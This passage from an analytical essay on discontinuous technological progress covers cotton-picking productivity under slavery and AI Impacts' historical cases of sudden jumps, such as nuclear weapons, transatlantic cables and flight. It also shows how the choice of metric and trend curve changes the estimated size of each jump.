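This mattered for productivity as well as total output. By 1840, the average cotton worker in the newer states produced twice as much as one in the Old South. Olmstead and Rhode (2010) found in *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* that output per worker rose about fourfold between 1800 and 1860. They attribute half of that rise to workers producing more in the same places and half to the movement of labour between regions. Neither half measures the effect of land alone, because breeders in the Mississippi Valley were developing new kinds of cotton that grew best in the valley's soils.

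### Why pickers brought in four times as much

After ginning, the next great constraint was picking, which nobody managed to mechanise before the Civil War. Many planters recorded how much each enslaved person picked each day. For their 2008 paper, Olmstead and Rhode collected about 704,800 of these entries, covering 6,200 people on 142 plantations. The average weight picked per person in a day, with the seeds still in, rose fourfold from 28 pounds in 1801 to 114 pounds in 1862, or 2.3% a year.

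Only 31 of the 509 plantation-years date from before 1820, but the rise is too big to be an accident of the small sample. Around 1860, three-quarters of the plantations had higher averages than any plantation in the data from before 1820.

Olmstead and Rhode give most of the credit to better plants. In 1806 Walter Burling brought seeds from Mexico City to Natchez, in what is now Mississippi. The Mexican plants had large bolls (the pods that hold the fibre), which opened wide and ripened at about the same time, so a picker could gather more in a day. Local planters spent years adapting them and crossing them with older varieties. By the late 1820s, Rush Nutt of Rodney, Mississippi, had produced a popular hybrid called Petit Gulf. Fibre made up at most about a quarter of the picked weight in the older varieties, but was often reported to make up a third in the new ones. One Mississippi planter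 thought the new seed was almost as important as the gin.

They also tested other explanations. Larger groups of pickers seemed to work faster, but the effect disappeared when they compared different years on the same plantation. Better land can't be the whole answer, because picking rates also more than doubled in the Old South. And if planters had simply become better at driving people, pickers of Sea Island cotton should have sped up too, but their rates barely changed.

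Baptist thinks this leaves out the main cause, torture. *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor* describes overseers who made everyone keep pace with the fastest worker in the row, cut out breaks and meals, and whipped those who fell behind. *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (Baptist, 2015) adds that pickers were whipped if they fell short of a daily minimum, and that their minimum was raised if they exceeded it. Baptist accepts that better seeds probably played some part.

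He has a good answer to the Sea Island comparison. On the coast, slaveholders usually set a fixed task for the day, and people could stop when they finished it, while inland they had to keep picking until dark. Sea Island rates might have stayed flat because of the task system, so the comparison can't show whether seeds or coercion made the difference. The tasks did not always protect people, though. In 1858 John Edwin Fripp of South Carolina wrote that he had whipped nearly all his pickers for doing no more than their task.

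Two smaller pieces of evidence better separate the effect of the plants from that of punishment. On one Louisiana plantation in 1847, people picked a variety called Mastodon on four of 86 days. They gathered 32% more on those days, after allowing for the date and for who was picking, though the owner and the threat of punishment were the same. On another Louisiana plantation, enslaved people averaged 74 pounds a day in the Octobers of the 1810s. In October 1866, after slavery had ended, twenty freed men and women there averaged 157 pounds a day over two days. Both samples are tiny, but they suggest that better plants raised the amount people could pick.

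Baptist also argues that picking rates stopped rising after emancipation and may have fallen. Olmstead and Rhode found much lower rates on some other plantations just after the war. So coercion very likely affected how hard people worked, but it is less convincing as the reason for a fourfold rise, because slaveholders already had whips and picking books in the first decade of the century. A reader who replied to Baptist's 2015 post, citing the sociologist John Clegg, pointed out that Baptist gives no direct evidence that new methods of coercion or faster picking techniques spread from place to place.

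The dispute has become bitter, with Olmstead and Rhode (2018), in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism*, accusing Baptist and two other historians of mishandling evidence. But neither side denies the violence, and Olmstead and Rhode's paper records whippings for picking too little. Most likely, better plants raised the amount a person could pick, and enslavers used violence to force people to pick that much. Without that violence, enslaved people might have worked shorter days as picking became easier.

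### How removing one bottleneck moves the limit

A simple example shows how the gin could matter a great deal without being the sole cause of the boom. In a hypothetical district, cotton must be grown, picked and ginned, and output can't exceed the capacity of the slowest stage. The district starts with enough land and labour to grow 400 bales a year, enough pickers for 200, and enough gins for 100. Growing capacity is twice picking capacity because, by Olmstead and Rhode's rough estimate, one person in the early years could pick only half the cotton he or she could plant and tend.

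| Situation | Can grow | Can pick | Can gin | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Gins become twice as good | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Gins become ten times as good | 400 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Ten times as good, with easier-picked plants | 400 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| The same, with twice the land and field workers | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |

A gin that is twice as good doubles the district's output, but one that is ten times as good also only doubles it at first, because there aren't enough pickers to supply more cotton. This is one reason the size of a technical jump is a poor guide to its economic effect.

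The example also shows how a labour-saving machine can increase the demand for labour. Suppose that ten people do the ginning and that each bale takes one person a whole season to pick. At the start, the district needs 100 pickers. Once the gins are twice as good, the same ten ginners can handle the cotton from 200 pickers, so there is work for another hundred. Planters who want to expand further will look for more land and more workers. In the American South, that meant taking land from Native nations and buying enslaved people.

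Output in the last row is eight times what it was at the start. Without better gins it would still be 100 bales, however much the land, labour and plants improved, and with better gins alone it would be only 200. It makes no sense to ask what percentage of the eightfold rise the gins caused, because the effect of each improvement depended on the others. India is a real case in which gins were not enough. From the 1830s, British officials and businessmen brought American gins, seeds and even planters there, but they still couldn't compete with American cotton. Baptist blames the lack of slave labour, while Olmstead and Rhode blame plants bred for different conditions.

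Real planters did not face a fixed limit on ginning, since they could always put more people to work on more foot gins. A slower gin meant that each pound of fibre took more labour. In 1801 an average picker brought in 28 pounds a day, of which perhaps seven were fibre, so 100 pounds of fibre took about 14 days to pick. Cleaning it took another four days on a foot gin, or less than half a day on a horse-driven saw gin. Switching from a foot gin to a saw gin cut the combined work from about 18 days to 15. Switching from a hand-cranked roller gin cut it from 34 days to 15.

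By 1862, picking 100 pounds of fibre took about three days. Decades of gradual improvement in picking had saved around 11 days, roughly three times what the saw gin saved a planter who already had foot gins.

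## Which technologies did jump, and why?

Whitney's gin brought at most 25 years of progress at once, but a few other inventions brought centuries of it. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists ten events that each caused a large, robust jump, meaning at least a hundred years of progress at once and a clear break from the earlier trend. The table below groups them by likely main cause. The grouping is rough because most of the events had several causes and the researchers often had to guess at them.

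| Main cause | Event | Metric | Old and new record | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New physical effect | First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight (TNT = 1) | 1.85 → 4,500 | about 7,000 |
| New physical effect | The material YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 35 → 93 kelvin | 140 |
| Threshold | First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 14 → 455 knots | 2,085 |
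| Threshold | Second cable, 1866 | Same | 455 → 35,000 knots | 1,335 |
| Threshold | First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers or weapons across the Atlantic | 26 → 106 knots | 351 |
| Threshold | First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | 288 → about 10,000 knots | about 500 |
| Unusual demand | Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 → 62.5 metres | over 1,000 |
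| Unusual demand | *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size (tonnage) | about 3,800 → 23,000 tons | 416 |
| Unusual demand | Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 17 → 42 kilometres | 227 |
| Unusual demand | George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 1,850 → 3,501 feet | 132 |

The ocean speeds are averages, the distance divided by the time the message, traveller or weapon took. A short message here means 140 characters. Concentrated spending is a fourth possible cause, and its best example is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first nuclear weapons.

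### New physical effects

Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release it by splitting atomic nuclei. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compared the energy per kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules, and compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel on the list, holds 142. Nothing on the list falls between hydrogen and the poorest nuclear material, which holds about 584,000 megajoules. Uranium holds about 80 million.

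Uranium holds some 17 million times as much energy as TNT by weight, so a nuclear bomb could waste nearly all of its fuel's energy and still beat every chemical explosive. The first bombs were only about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, partly because their weight included the casing and machinery.

Even when physics allows a new technology to far outperform the old one, progress may not jump, because the first version may be very bad. Jet engines can push a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to take the land speed record beat it only narrowly. The rate of progress then rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, according to AI Impacts. The first nuclear weapons could likewise have turned out hardly better than TNT.

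Grace argued that this was impossible because of how a chain reaction works. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A bomb needs at least a critical mass, and once it has that, the explosion is enormous.

A reader objected that very weak nuclear weapons are possible. The United States later built one, the Davy Crockett, with the power of only ten tons of TNT. Another reader replied that this weapon was small, so its power by weight was closer to that of other nuclear weapons. The first reader also cited the "fizzle", in which impure plutonium starts reacting too early and blows the bomb apart before it has released as much energy as a thousand tons of TNT.

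But even a fizzle would have been a very large jump. The first bombs weighed about four and a half tons. If one had fizzled with the power of 500 tons of TNT, it would have been about 110 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, or 60 times as powerful as the same weight of the best chemical explosive. That is almost six doublings. Explosive power by weight had been doubling about every 600 years, so the jump would have equaled roughly 3,500 years of progress at the earlier rate. The critical mass may have made the jump bigger, but the gap between chemical and nuclear energy was enough to cause one. AI Impacts came to a similar view in its later study of explosives.

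The other case is superconductors, materials that carry electricity with no resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists discovered the first one, mercury, in 1911. It superconducts below 4.2 kelvin, about four degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by only 0.41 kelvin a year on average. A theory from 1957 seemed to put the limit at about 30 kelvin.

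In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, which was a surprise for the theory but not far above the trend. The next year a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* measures this against a straight line:

*(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 = about 140 years*

More records followed quickly, and by 1993 the best material superconducted at 133 kelvin at ordinary pressure. (Some materials do better under very high pressure.) Progress then almost stopped, and according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, that record stood for more than thirty years. Sabine's Newsletter reports that researchers in Texas have since raised it to 151 kelvin. A gain of 18 kelvin in about 33 years is roughly half a kelvin a year, close to the rate before 1986. The 1986 discovery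 opened up a family of related materials, and researchers seem to have found most of the best ones within a few years.

New science doesn't usually have this effect. Grace used a list of major discoveries to estimate that the twentieth century had about seventy as important as these two, and most of them did not immediately let anyone do something new.

### Crossing a threshold

Until 1919, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. The record for passenger liners had risen from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. AI Impacts calculates that at the liners' rate of progress, it would have taken another 351 years to reach this speed.

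Planes had been improving since 1903, without any sudden fourfold increase in speed, but none could carry enough fuel to cross the ocean nonstop, and The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* notes that there were few places to stop on the way. A crew had crossed in several hops a few weeks before Alcock and Brown, but it took them more than ten days. Grace's explanation is that years of gradual improvement in speed showed up in the record all at once, when planes could finally fly about 1,600 miles without landing.

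A simple model shows how large such a jump should be. Suppose that ships gain *s* knots a year and planes gain *p* knots a year. When planes first appear, they are *L* years ahead of the trend for ships, but their range is only *R*₀. To enter the contest they need a range of *R*\*. If range grows exponentially at rate *r*, the wait until they can cross is:

*w = ln(R\* ÷ R₀) ÷ r*

During the wait, the planes' lead over the ships grows by *p − s* knots every year. Dividing this by *s* turns it into years of progress in ships, so:

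*size of jump in years = L + (p ÷ s − 1) × w*

The 1919 figures are as follows.

- Ships gained about 15 knots in 68 years, so *s* is 0.221 knots a year.
- The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach 30 miles per hour, or 26 knots. Grace estimates that this was about six years ahead of the ships, so *L* is 6.
- Planes went from 26 to 106 knots in 15.5 years, so *p* is 5.16 knots a year.
- Their range grew from perhaps 800 feet to 1,600 miles, or about 10,600 times. Doing that in 15.5 years means doubling every 14 months, which makes *r* about 0.6.

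The wait is then ln(10,600) ÷ 0.6, or 15.5 years, and the jump is:

*6 + (5.16 ÷ 0.221 − 1) × 15.5 = about 352 years*

The result has to match AI Impacts' figure, because the planes' rate of improvement comes from the same flight. The model adds an account of where the years came from. Only six come from the planes' lead in 1903, and the other 346 built up while planes were too short-ranged to compete. Even the six are doubtful, because they come from comparing a plane's top speed with a ship's average speed over a whole voyage. If range had doubled every seven months, planes would have crossed in 1911 and the jump would have been about 180 years. If planes had gained speed no faster than ships, the jump would have been too small to count.

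The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case, because a missile's range and speed are tied together. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a stone thrown at the best angle with speed *v* travels a distance of *v*² ÷ *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. So the speed needed to cover a distance *d* is:

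*v = √(g × d)*

A ballistic missile needs a launch speed of about 5,000 metres per second to travel 1,600 miles. At the best angle, 45 degrees, its horizontal speed is about 70% of that, or 6,900 knots. The record for planes in AI Impacts' data was 288 knots, so a ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic had to be more than twenty times as fast. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that a missile would have had to travel slower than 2,314 knots for the jump to be less than a century of progress, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, probably averaged about 10,000 knots. Grace estimates that it cut the time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

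Transatlantic telegraph cables also had to reach a threshold, since a cable can't carry messages until it spans the whole ocean. People had already been using telegraphs on land for years, but messages between London and New York still went by ship and took more than a week.

The first transatlantic cable, in 1858, worked very badly. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) recounts that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send. The signals were so weak that operators had to repeat and confirm them. An engineer raised the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages. Grace calculates that at the greeting's rate of six words an hour, a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The jump of more than two thousand years in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* thus applies only to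 short messages.

Lasting service began in July 1866. An attempt the year before had failed when the cable snapped after more than a thousand miles had been laid. The new cable carried a short message almost eighty times as fast as the first, so the table lists the same invention twice. Most of the eight-year gap between the two cables came from a lack of money and public confidence. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a cable, and Grace suspects that fast communication across the Atlantic would have come years later without him. But that delay would hardly have changed the size of either jump.

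### What the Manhattan Project's money changed

From about 1939, most physicists thought nuclear weapons were possible, and the United States had built some by 1945. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars over several years, equal to roughly 1% of national output in one wartime year. About 90% of that went to building factories and producing the nuclear material.

This burst of spending probably affected the date of the jump more than its size. If a cheaper project had taken twenty years longer, the bomb would still have been about 6,980 years ahead of the trend instead of 7,000. Grace reasoned similarly that even with tiny budgets spread over centuries, the world would have gone from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones, without feeble ones in between.

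Wartime haste explains much of the cost. The project spent about half its money on trying several ways of enriching uranium at the same time, and other countries later built bombs for much less. Spending may still have mattered, because if a bomb needs a huge factory before it can produce any explosion, nobody can start with a small, cheap version and improve it. The technology then appears only when somebody is willing to pay the whole minimum cost at once.

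Delay instead makes a jump bigger when the cause is a threshold like the one for planes. If nobody had paid for long-range planes until 1930, other planes would have kept getting faster, and the first crossing would have been a bigger jump. The bombers left over from the war and the *Daily Mail*'s large cash prize for a non-stop flight may therefore have reduced the 1919 jump by making it happen sooner.

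### Unusual demand

A record can also jump because somebody suddenly wants something that nobody had wanted enough to pay for. The best example is the Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from about 75 miles away in 1918. To travel that far, the shells had to rise about 42 kilometres. The highest earlier shot that AI Impacts found, from another German gun in 1914, reached about 17 kilometres. (Grace's summary gives the earlier record as about one mile, but the 227-year estimate relies on the higher figure.)

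The Paris Gun was a poor weapon. *Paris Gun begins bombardment of Paris* reports that the 120-kilogram shells carried only seven kilograms of explosive, the barrel wore out after 65 shots, and the gun was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. The 351 shells fired at Paris killed 256 people and wounded 620. The German army seems to have used the gun mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building.

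If so, the jump reflects what people chose to build rather than what they knew how to build. The evidence is also weaker than it is for nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) says its list could easily be missing other high shots between 1900 and 1918. But even if progress had been spread evenly over the four years since the 1914 gun, each year would still have brought more than fifty extra years' worth.

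The *Great Eastern* also had little practical success. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, designed it to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling, but there were never enough passengers for that route. The ship crossed the Atlantic instead, competing with faster and better ships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) includes a report that an early American venture brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected. The ship eventually laid telegraph cables, including the successful one of 1866.

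The *Great Eastern* was 692 feet long and could only have been built with an iron hull, because the longest wooden warships of the time, at about 335 feet, were already splitting at the seams. Two years later HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two iron-hulled, armoured warships, caused a 77-year jump in the tonnage of British warships. Iron therefore made a jump in ship size likely, while Brunel's ambition, along with poor business judgment, made the *Great Eastern* far larger than the market wanted.

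There was real demand for the George Washington Bridge, which joins New York City to New Jersey. STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes a public outcry for new roads and bridges as people bought cars and moved to the suburbs. By 2016, the bridge was the busiest road bridge in the world. Its towers stand close to the two shores, so the width of the Hudson largely determined the length of its span.

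A more flexible design also helped. Engineers usually gave long suspension bridges a stiff deck, about one foot thick for every 60 feet of span. Othmar Ammann, who designed the George Washington Bridge, relied on a then-unconfirmed theory that a very long deck would be heavy enough to steady itself. The bridge's upper deck was about one foot thick for every 350 feet of span. *George Washington Bridge*, from the engineers' society ASCE, credits this design with saving nearly $10 million.

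The cause of the oldest jump, Djoser's pyramid, is the hardest to judge. The pyramid began as a mastaba, a flat-topped Egyptian tomb. World History Encyclopedia's *The Step Pyramid of Djoser at Saqqara* describes how the builders changed the plan several times and ended up with six mastaba-like levels, one on top of another. They used stone where earlier builders had used mud brick and reeds, and they tilted the blocks inwards to stop the weight from pushing the monument apart. Both technique and the king's wish for a huge tomb mattered.

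Later kings wanted even bigger pyramids, and in about a hundred years five record-breaking pyramids in a row raised the tallest height to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later. The long pause suggests that demand had much to do with the jump, because the Egyptians can hardly have reached the limit of building technology for the next four thousand years. The size of the jump is very uncertain. There are few records from before the pyramids, and Grace suspected that the previous record holder, a temple platform in what is now Iraq, may have been about twice as tall as its listed 13 metres.

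### Famous inventions with no clear jump

Some of the inventions most often called revolutionary are not among the ten. Penicillin is one, at least judging by AI Impacts' figures for syphilis, a major early use of the drug. American deaths from syphilis fell a great deal around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely.

Before penicillin, doctors already had an effective drug for syphilis, nicknamed the "magic bullet". It seems to have worked about as well as penicillin when patients took it, but it was terrible to take. Penicillin was much easier on patients, so more of them probably got treated. Even this improvement continued a fast trend, since not long before, doctors had been giving patients mercury or deliberately infecting them with malaria. The researchers lacked good data on how unpleasant or costly the treatments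 were, and they did not examine penicillin's effect on other infections, so it may have caused a jump that they did not measure.

Printing is an unclear case for a different reason. The inflation-adjusted price of books in England fell sharply after printing arrived, but it seems to have fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The price record is so short that the second fall does not stand out. Printing had a clearer effect on the growth rate of book production. The number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and it began doubling every 43 years, which is fivefold growth in a century.

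AI Impacts found that other guns of the time already fired about as fast as breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the back of the barrel. These rifles had also seemed likely to have caused a jump in firing speed.

Nuclear weapons, the biggest jump of the modern period by weight, show no clear jump in cost. AI Impacts' rough estimates, in 2014 dollars, are:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
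|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| One more atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| A planned American arsenal of 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The early bombs look slightly more expensive than TNT, but the figures for conventional explosives leave out the cost of the rest of the bomb and of delivering it. One plane could carry an atomic bomb, while the same explosive power in ordinary bombs would have needed many planes and crews. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, thought progress might have been more sudden once these costs were included.

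Grace also considered two explanations for why cost might improve more smoothly than power by weight. The one that fits the evidence better is that people search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. Armies care about what an explosion costs, and perhaps a little less about what the explosive weighs. This explanation also fits the broader pattern AI Impacts found, in which jumps were much more common in features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in its overall performance. But a single comparison based on uncertain prices is weak support for it. The other explanation is that people start a project as soon as it becomes worth its price, so nobody ever finds a sudden bargain. That can't be what happened with nuclear weapons, because hardly anybody had thought them possible until a few years earlier, and no government had been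 waiting for the price to fall.

### How the choice of curve or metric changes the result

Against a hyperbola, the *Great Eastern*'s jump of about 400 years shrinks to 11 or 13, because of the curve's shape. AI Impacts found that the tonnage of British warships fitted this formula well, where *c* and *d* are constants:

*tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)*

The constant *c* is negative, so the denominator shrinks every year and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted ship size becomes infinite. The formula therefore predicts every possible size by 1869, and a ship launched in 1858 can't be more than about 11 years early, however large it is. This makes the low figure little guide to how unusual the *Great Eastern* was, though the warships' faster-than-exponential growth makes 416 years doubtful too.

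Measuring length gives a third figure. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress in Technological Trends* found that the *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as earlier passenger ships and that no ship exceeded its length until 1899, so by this measure it was about 41 years early. Length makes the ship look less extraordinary than volume does, because a ship 1.8 times as long as another of the same shape has almost six times the volume.

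Seven of the ten jumps are sensitive to a simpler choice. AI Impacts measured them against a straight line. The same data give much smaller jumps against percentage growth:

| Event | Jump against a straight line | Jump against percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| First cable, 1858 | 2,085 years | about 200 years |
| Second cable, 1866 | 1,335 years | about 12 years |
| Transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 years | about 100 years |
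| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 years | about 30 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 years | about 60 years |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | 140 years | about 35 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 132 years | about 55 years |

All seven are still jumps of more than ten years, but only the first cable's jump is still clearly more than a century. The second cable's jump shrinks the most because its trend includes the first cable. After one increase of more than thirtyfold, another looks much less surprising in percentage terms.

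A straight-line trend is sometimes a better choice than a curve. Before 1986, the record temperature for superconductors had risen fairly steadily, so the data gave no reason to use a curve. For bridges, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* says that neither kind of trend fits well. The missile's trend uses only a few points from the 1930s and 1940s, when planes were getting faster very quickly. It is safe to say that each of these seven inventions came earlier than expected, but the estimates of how many centuries earlier are much less certain.

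Measuring progress in percentages can also make a jump larger. Sempere also studied the fastest trips around the world. In 1870, liners and trains cut the record by 525 days, which was 740 years ahead of the trend measured in days and 1,986 years ahead measured in percentages. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 27.5 years ahead in percentages but only one year ahead in hours saved, because at the old rate the record would soon have reached zero.

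Changing what counts as a record can make a jump disappear. When AI Impacts (2022) repeated its altitude study using only heights that people had reached, the Paris Gun no longer counted, and the largest jump since 1800 was Gagarin's flight, at 23 years. The jump from the telegraph cables also disappears on a broader metric, which multiplies how much information a technology can carry by how far it can carry it. Using that metric, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015. The metric includes telegraphs on land, so it was already rising before anyone laid a cable across the Atlantic. AI Impacts later found errors in the study but thought its conclusion would probably hold.

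## How often do jumps turn up when researchers count them?

AI Impacts found at least one jump in about half of the trends it examined, and a large, robust one in about a third. Both shares are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. The best attempt at a fairer sample suggests that closer to one technology in ten has a large, robust jump at some point in its history, though that figure depends partly on a guess.

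### The AI Impacts totals

AI Impacts and Grace give these counts for the 38 trends.

| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Separate events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

The jumps outnumber the events because one event can break several records. Djoser's pyramid counts three times because the researchers kept three slightly different lists of tall structures. The *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight each count twice.

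The share with jumps also depends on whether you count trends or areas of technology. The 12 trends with a large, robust jump come from nine of the 21 areas, so the share is 32% by trend and 43% by area. About 60 of the 88 jumps are in the heights of structures, the sizes of ships and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

### Rare in time but a large part of progress

AI Impacts found that a trend had, on average, 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or one every thousand years. These jumps still accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend, because each one delivered more than a century of progress at once.

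Suppose a record improves by one unit a year for a thousand years, except for one year when it improves by 163 units. The jump takes up a thousandth of the time, but its share of the progress is:

*163 ÷ (999 + 163) = 14%*

The average of 14% includes many trends with no such jump. In trends with at least one, these jumps accounted for 38% of the progress.

The yearly figure depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts worked out a rate for each trend that it could reasonably compare, then averaged the rates. Pooling all the years instead gives only about 0.02% a year, even with jumps of every size included, because the pool contains thousands of early years with poor data. The altitude trend alone begins around 350,000 BC.

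A rough estimate for modern times is close to the 0.1% figure. All ten events except Djoser's pyramid happened between 1858 and 1987, and these later events account for 11 of the 14 jumps. If every trend had covered the two centuries after 1800, there would be 11 jumps in 7,600 years of records, or 0.14% a year. Many trends covered less time, so the modern rate for this sample was probably somewhat higher. Grace saw no obvious rise in the rate since 1800, and seven of the nine events that caused robust jumps after 1900 had happened by 1960.

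If the chance were 0.1% every year, a trend would have about a 10% chance of a large, robust jump in a century. Another estimate uses data points instead of years. About 1.4% of new data points in a trend, or one in seventy, were large, robust jumps.

### Why the count gives only a loose upper bound

The researchers chose trends that people thought had changed suddenly, so the 32% can't serve as a base rate for technology in general. The true rate could be much lower. Suppose 40 of 1,000 trends contain a large, robust jump, and people suggest 20 of those 40 for study but only 40 of the other 960. The researchers would find jumps in 20 of the 60 suggestions, or 33%, although the true rate is 4%. Nobody knows how strongly suddenness affected the real suggestions, so nobody can calculate the true rate from the 32%.

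The bound is "loose" because the count could also have missed jumps. AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history. A sparse record can hide a jump, or make the earlier trend too unclear for a real jump to qualify as robust.

The search may also have been worse at finding jumps than its design implies. At first, many suggestions turned out not to be jumps, which Grace took as a sign that jumps were rare. Later the team received better suggestions and found many jumps where it hadn't particularly been looking, such as those from the two cotton gins before Whitney's. If people are bad at guessing which trends contain jumps, the sample is less biased than it seems. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than expected, "though still not that common", but added that many of the extra ones would not look remarkable on a graph.

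Korzekwa (2020) recalled in *Description vs simulated prediction* that the team also disagreed about what it was trying to learn. The title points to two possible aims: describing how progress happened and testing what somebody could have predicted at the time. The choice affects the count of jumps in land speed records. Someone who expected cars to keep gaining speed at their average pace since the first record would never have seen a record ten or more years ahead of that trend, but someone who expected each recent pace to continue would have seen four jumps, of 12 to 25 years.

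### Where jumps were most common

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they measured. A "feature" is something good about a product or material that is far from its whole purpose, such as a ship's size. A performance metric is closer to that purpose, such as the pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day with a gin.

| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
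| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature, such as the brightness of a light source | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Product features had 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.3 for product performance. Only three metrics tried to capture overall value, including costs, and none of them jumped. (The five jumps in the last row are all in the number of books produced.)

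This fits the claim in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that jumps of more than about ten years' progress seem rare on "natural and desirable metrics". If people care mainly about performance and value, most of the 88 jumps were on metrics they care about less.

But the pattern rests on few subjects, since structures, ships and Atlantic crossings supply about 60 of the 73 jumps in product features. Features are also easier to measure than value. A historian can look up the length of a ship, but the full value of a treatment or a cotton gin depends on prices and side effects that nobody recorded, so some jumps in value may have gone uncounted.

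Grace also noticed that all ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, while trends that kept one shape were about half as likely to have any. This could help forecasters only if the change in shape came before the jump, and a jump can itself make a trend seem to change shape.

### Jumps and changes in growth rate

Grace counted a sharp change of pace in 15 trends, and 14 of them had a jump at the same time. Those 14 were among the 20 trends with jumps. Of the 18 trends without jumps, at most one had a sharp change of pace.

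Flight is one example. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend. Average progress then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. The brightness of artificial light changed even more. It had been growing by about half a percent a year until argon flashes, intense bursts of light from shocked gas, produced a jump of roughly a thousand years in 1943. Over the next 65 years, growth averaged 90% a year, mostly because of lasers. (Grace did not count the argon jump as robust, because the earlier record was too thin.)

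One technology overtaking another can cause both changes. Suppose balloons hold an altitude record that rises by 100 metres a year, while rockets start much lower but gain 1,000 metres a year. When the rockets pass the balloons, the overall record begins rising ten times as fast, although neither technology is improving faster than before. If something prevents rockets from competing until they can fly much higher than balloons, the record also jumps, as the record for crossing the Atlantic did when planes first made the trip.

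Grace concluded that if the link is real, people should expect more fast progress after a jump, not a return to the old pace. But the faster pace can be brief, as it was with the Egyptian pyramids.

### Sempere's fairer sample

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *Added techprior database* (2020) by studying 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology. Wikipedia's editors had no obvious reason to favour technologies with jumps, and the list includes roller coasters, condoms and perpetual motion machines. Sempere read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history plausibly contained a jump and how big the jump was.

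| Judgement | Number | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Big jump | 12 | aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors, a method of copying DNA |
| Medium jump | 9 | including steam engines, railways, glass and television |
| Small jump | 11 | including bicycles, batteries, paper and telescopes |
| Probably none | 18 | including photography, telephones, ceramics and hearing aids |

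The first three rows include 13 technologies for which Sempere thought only that there might have been a jump.

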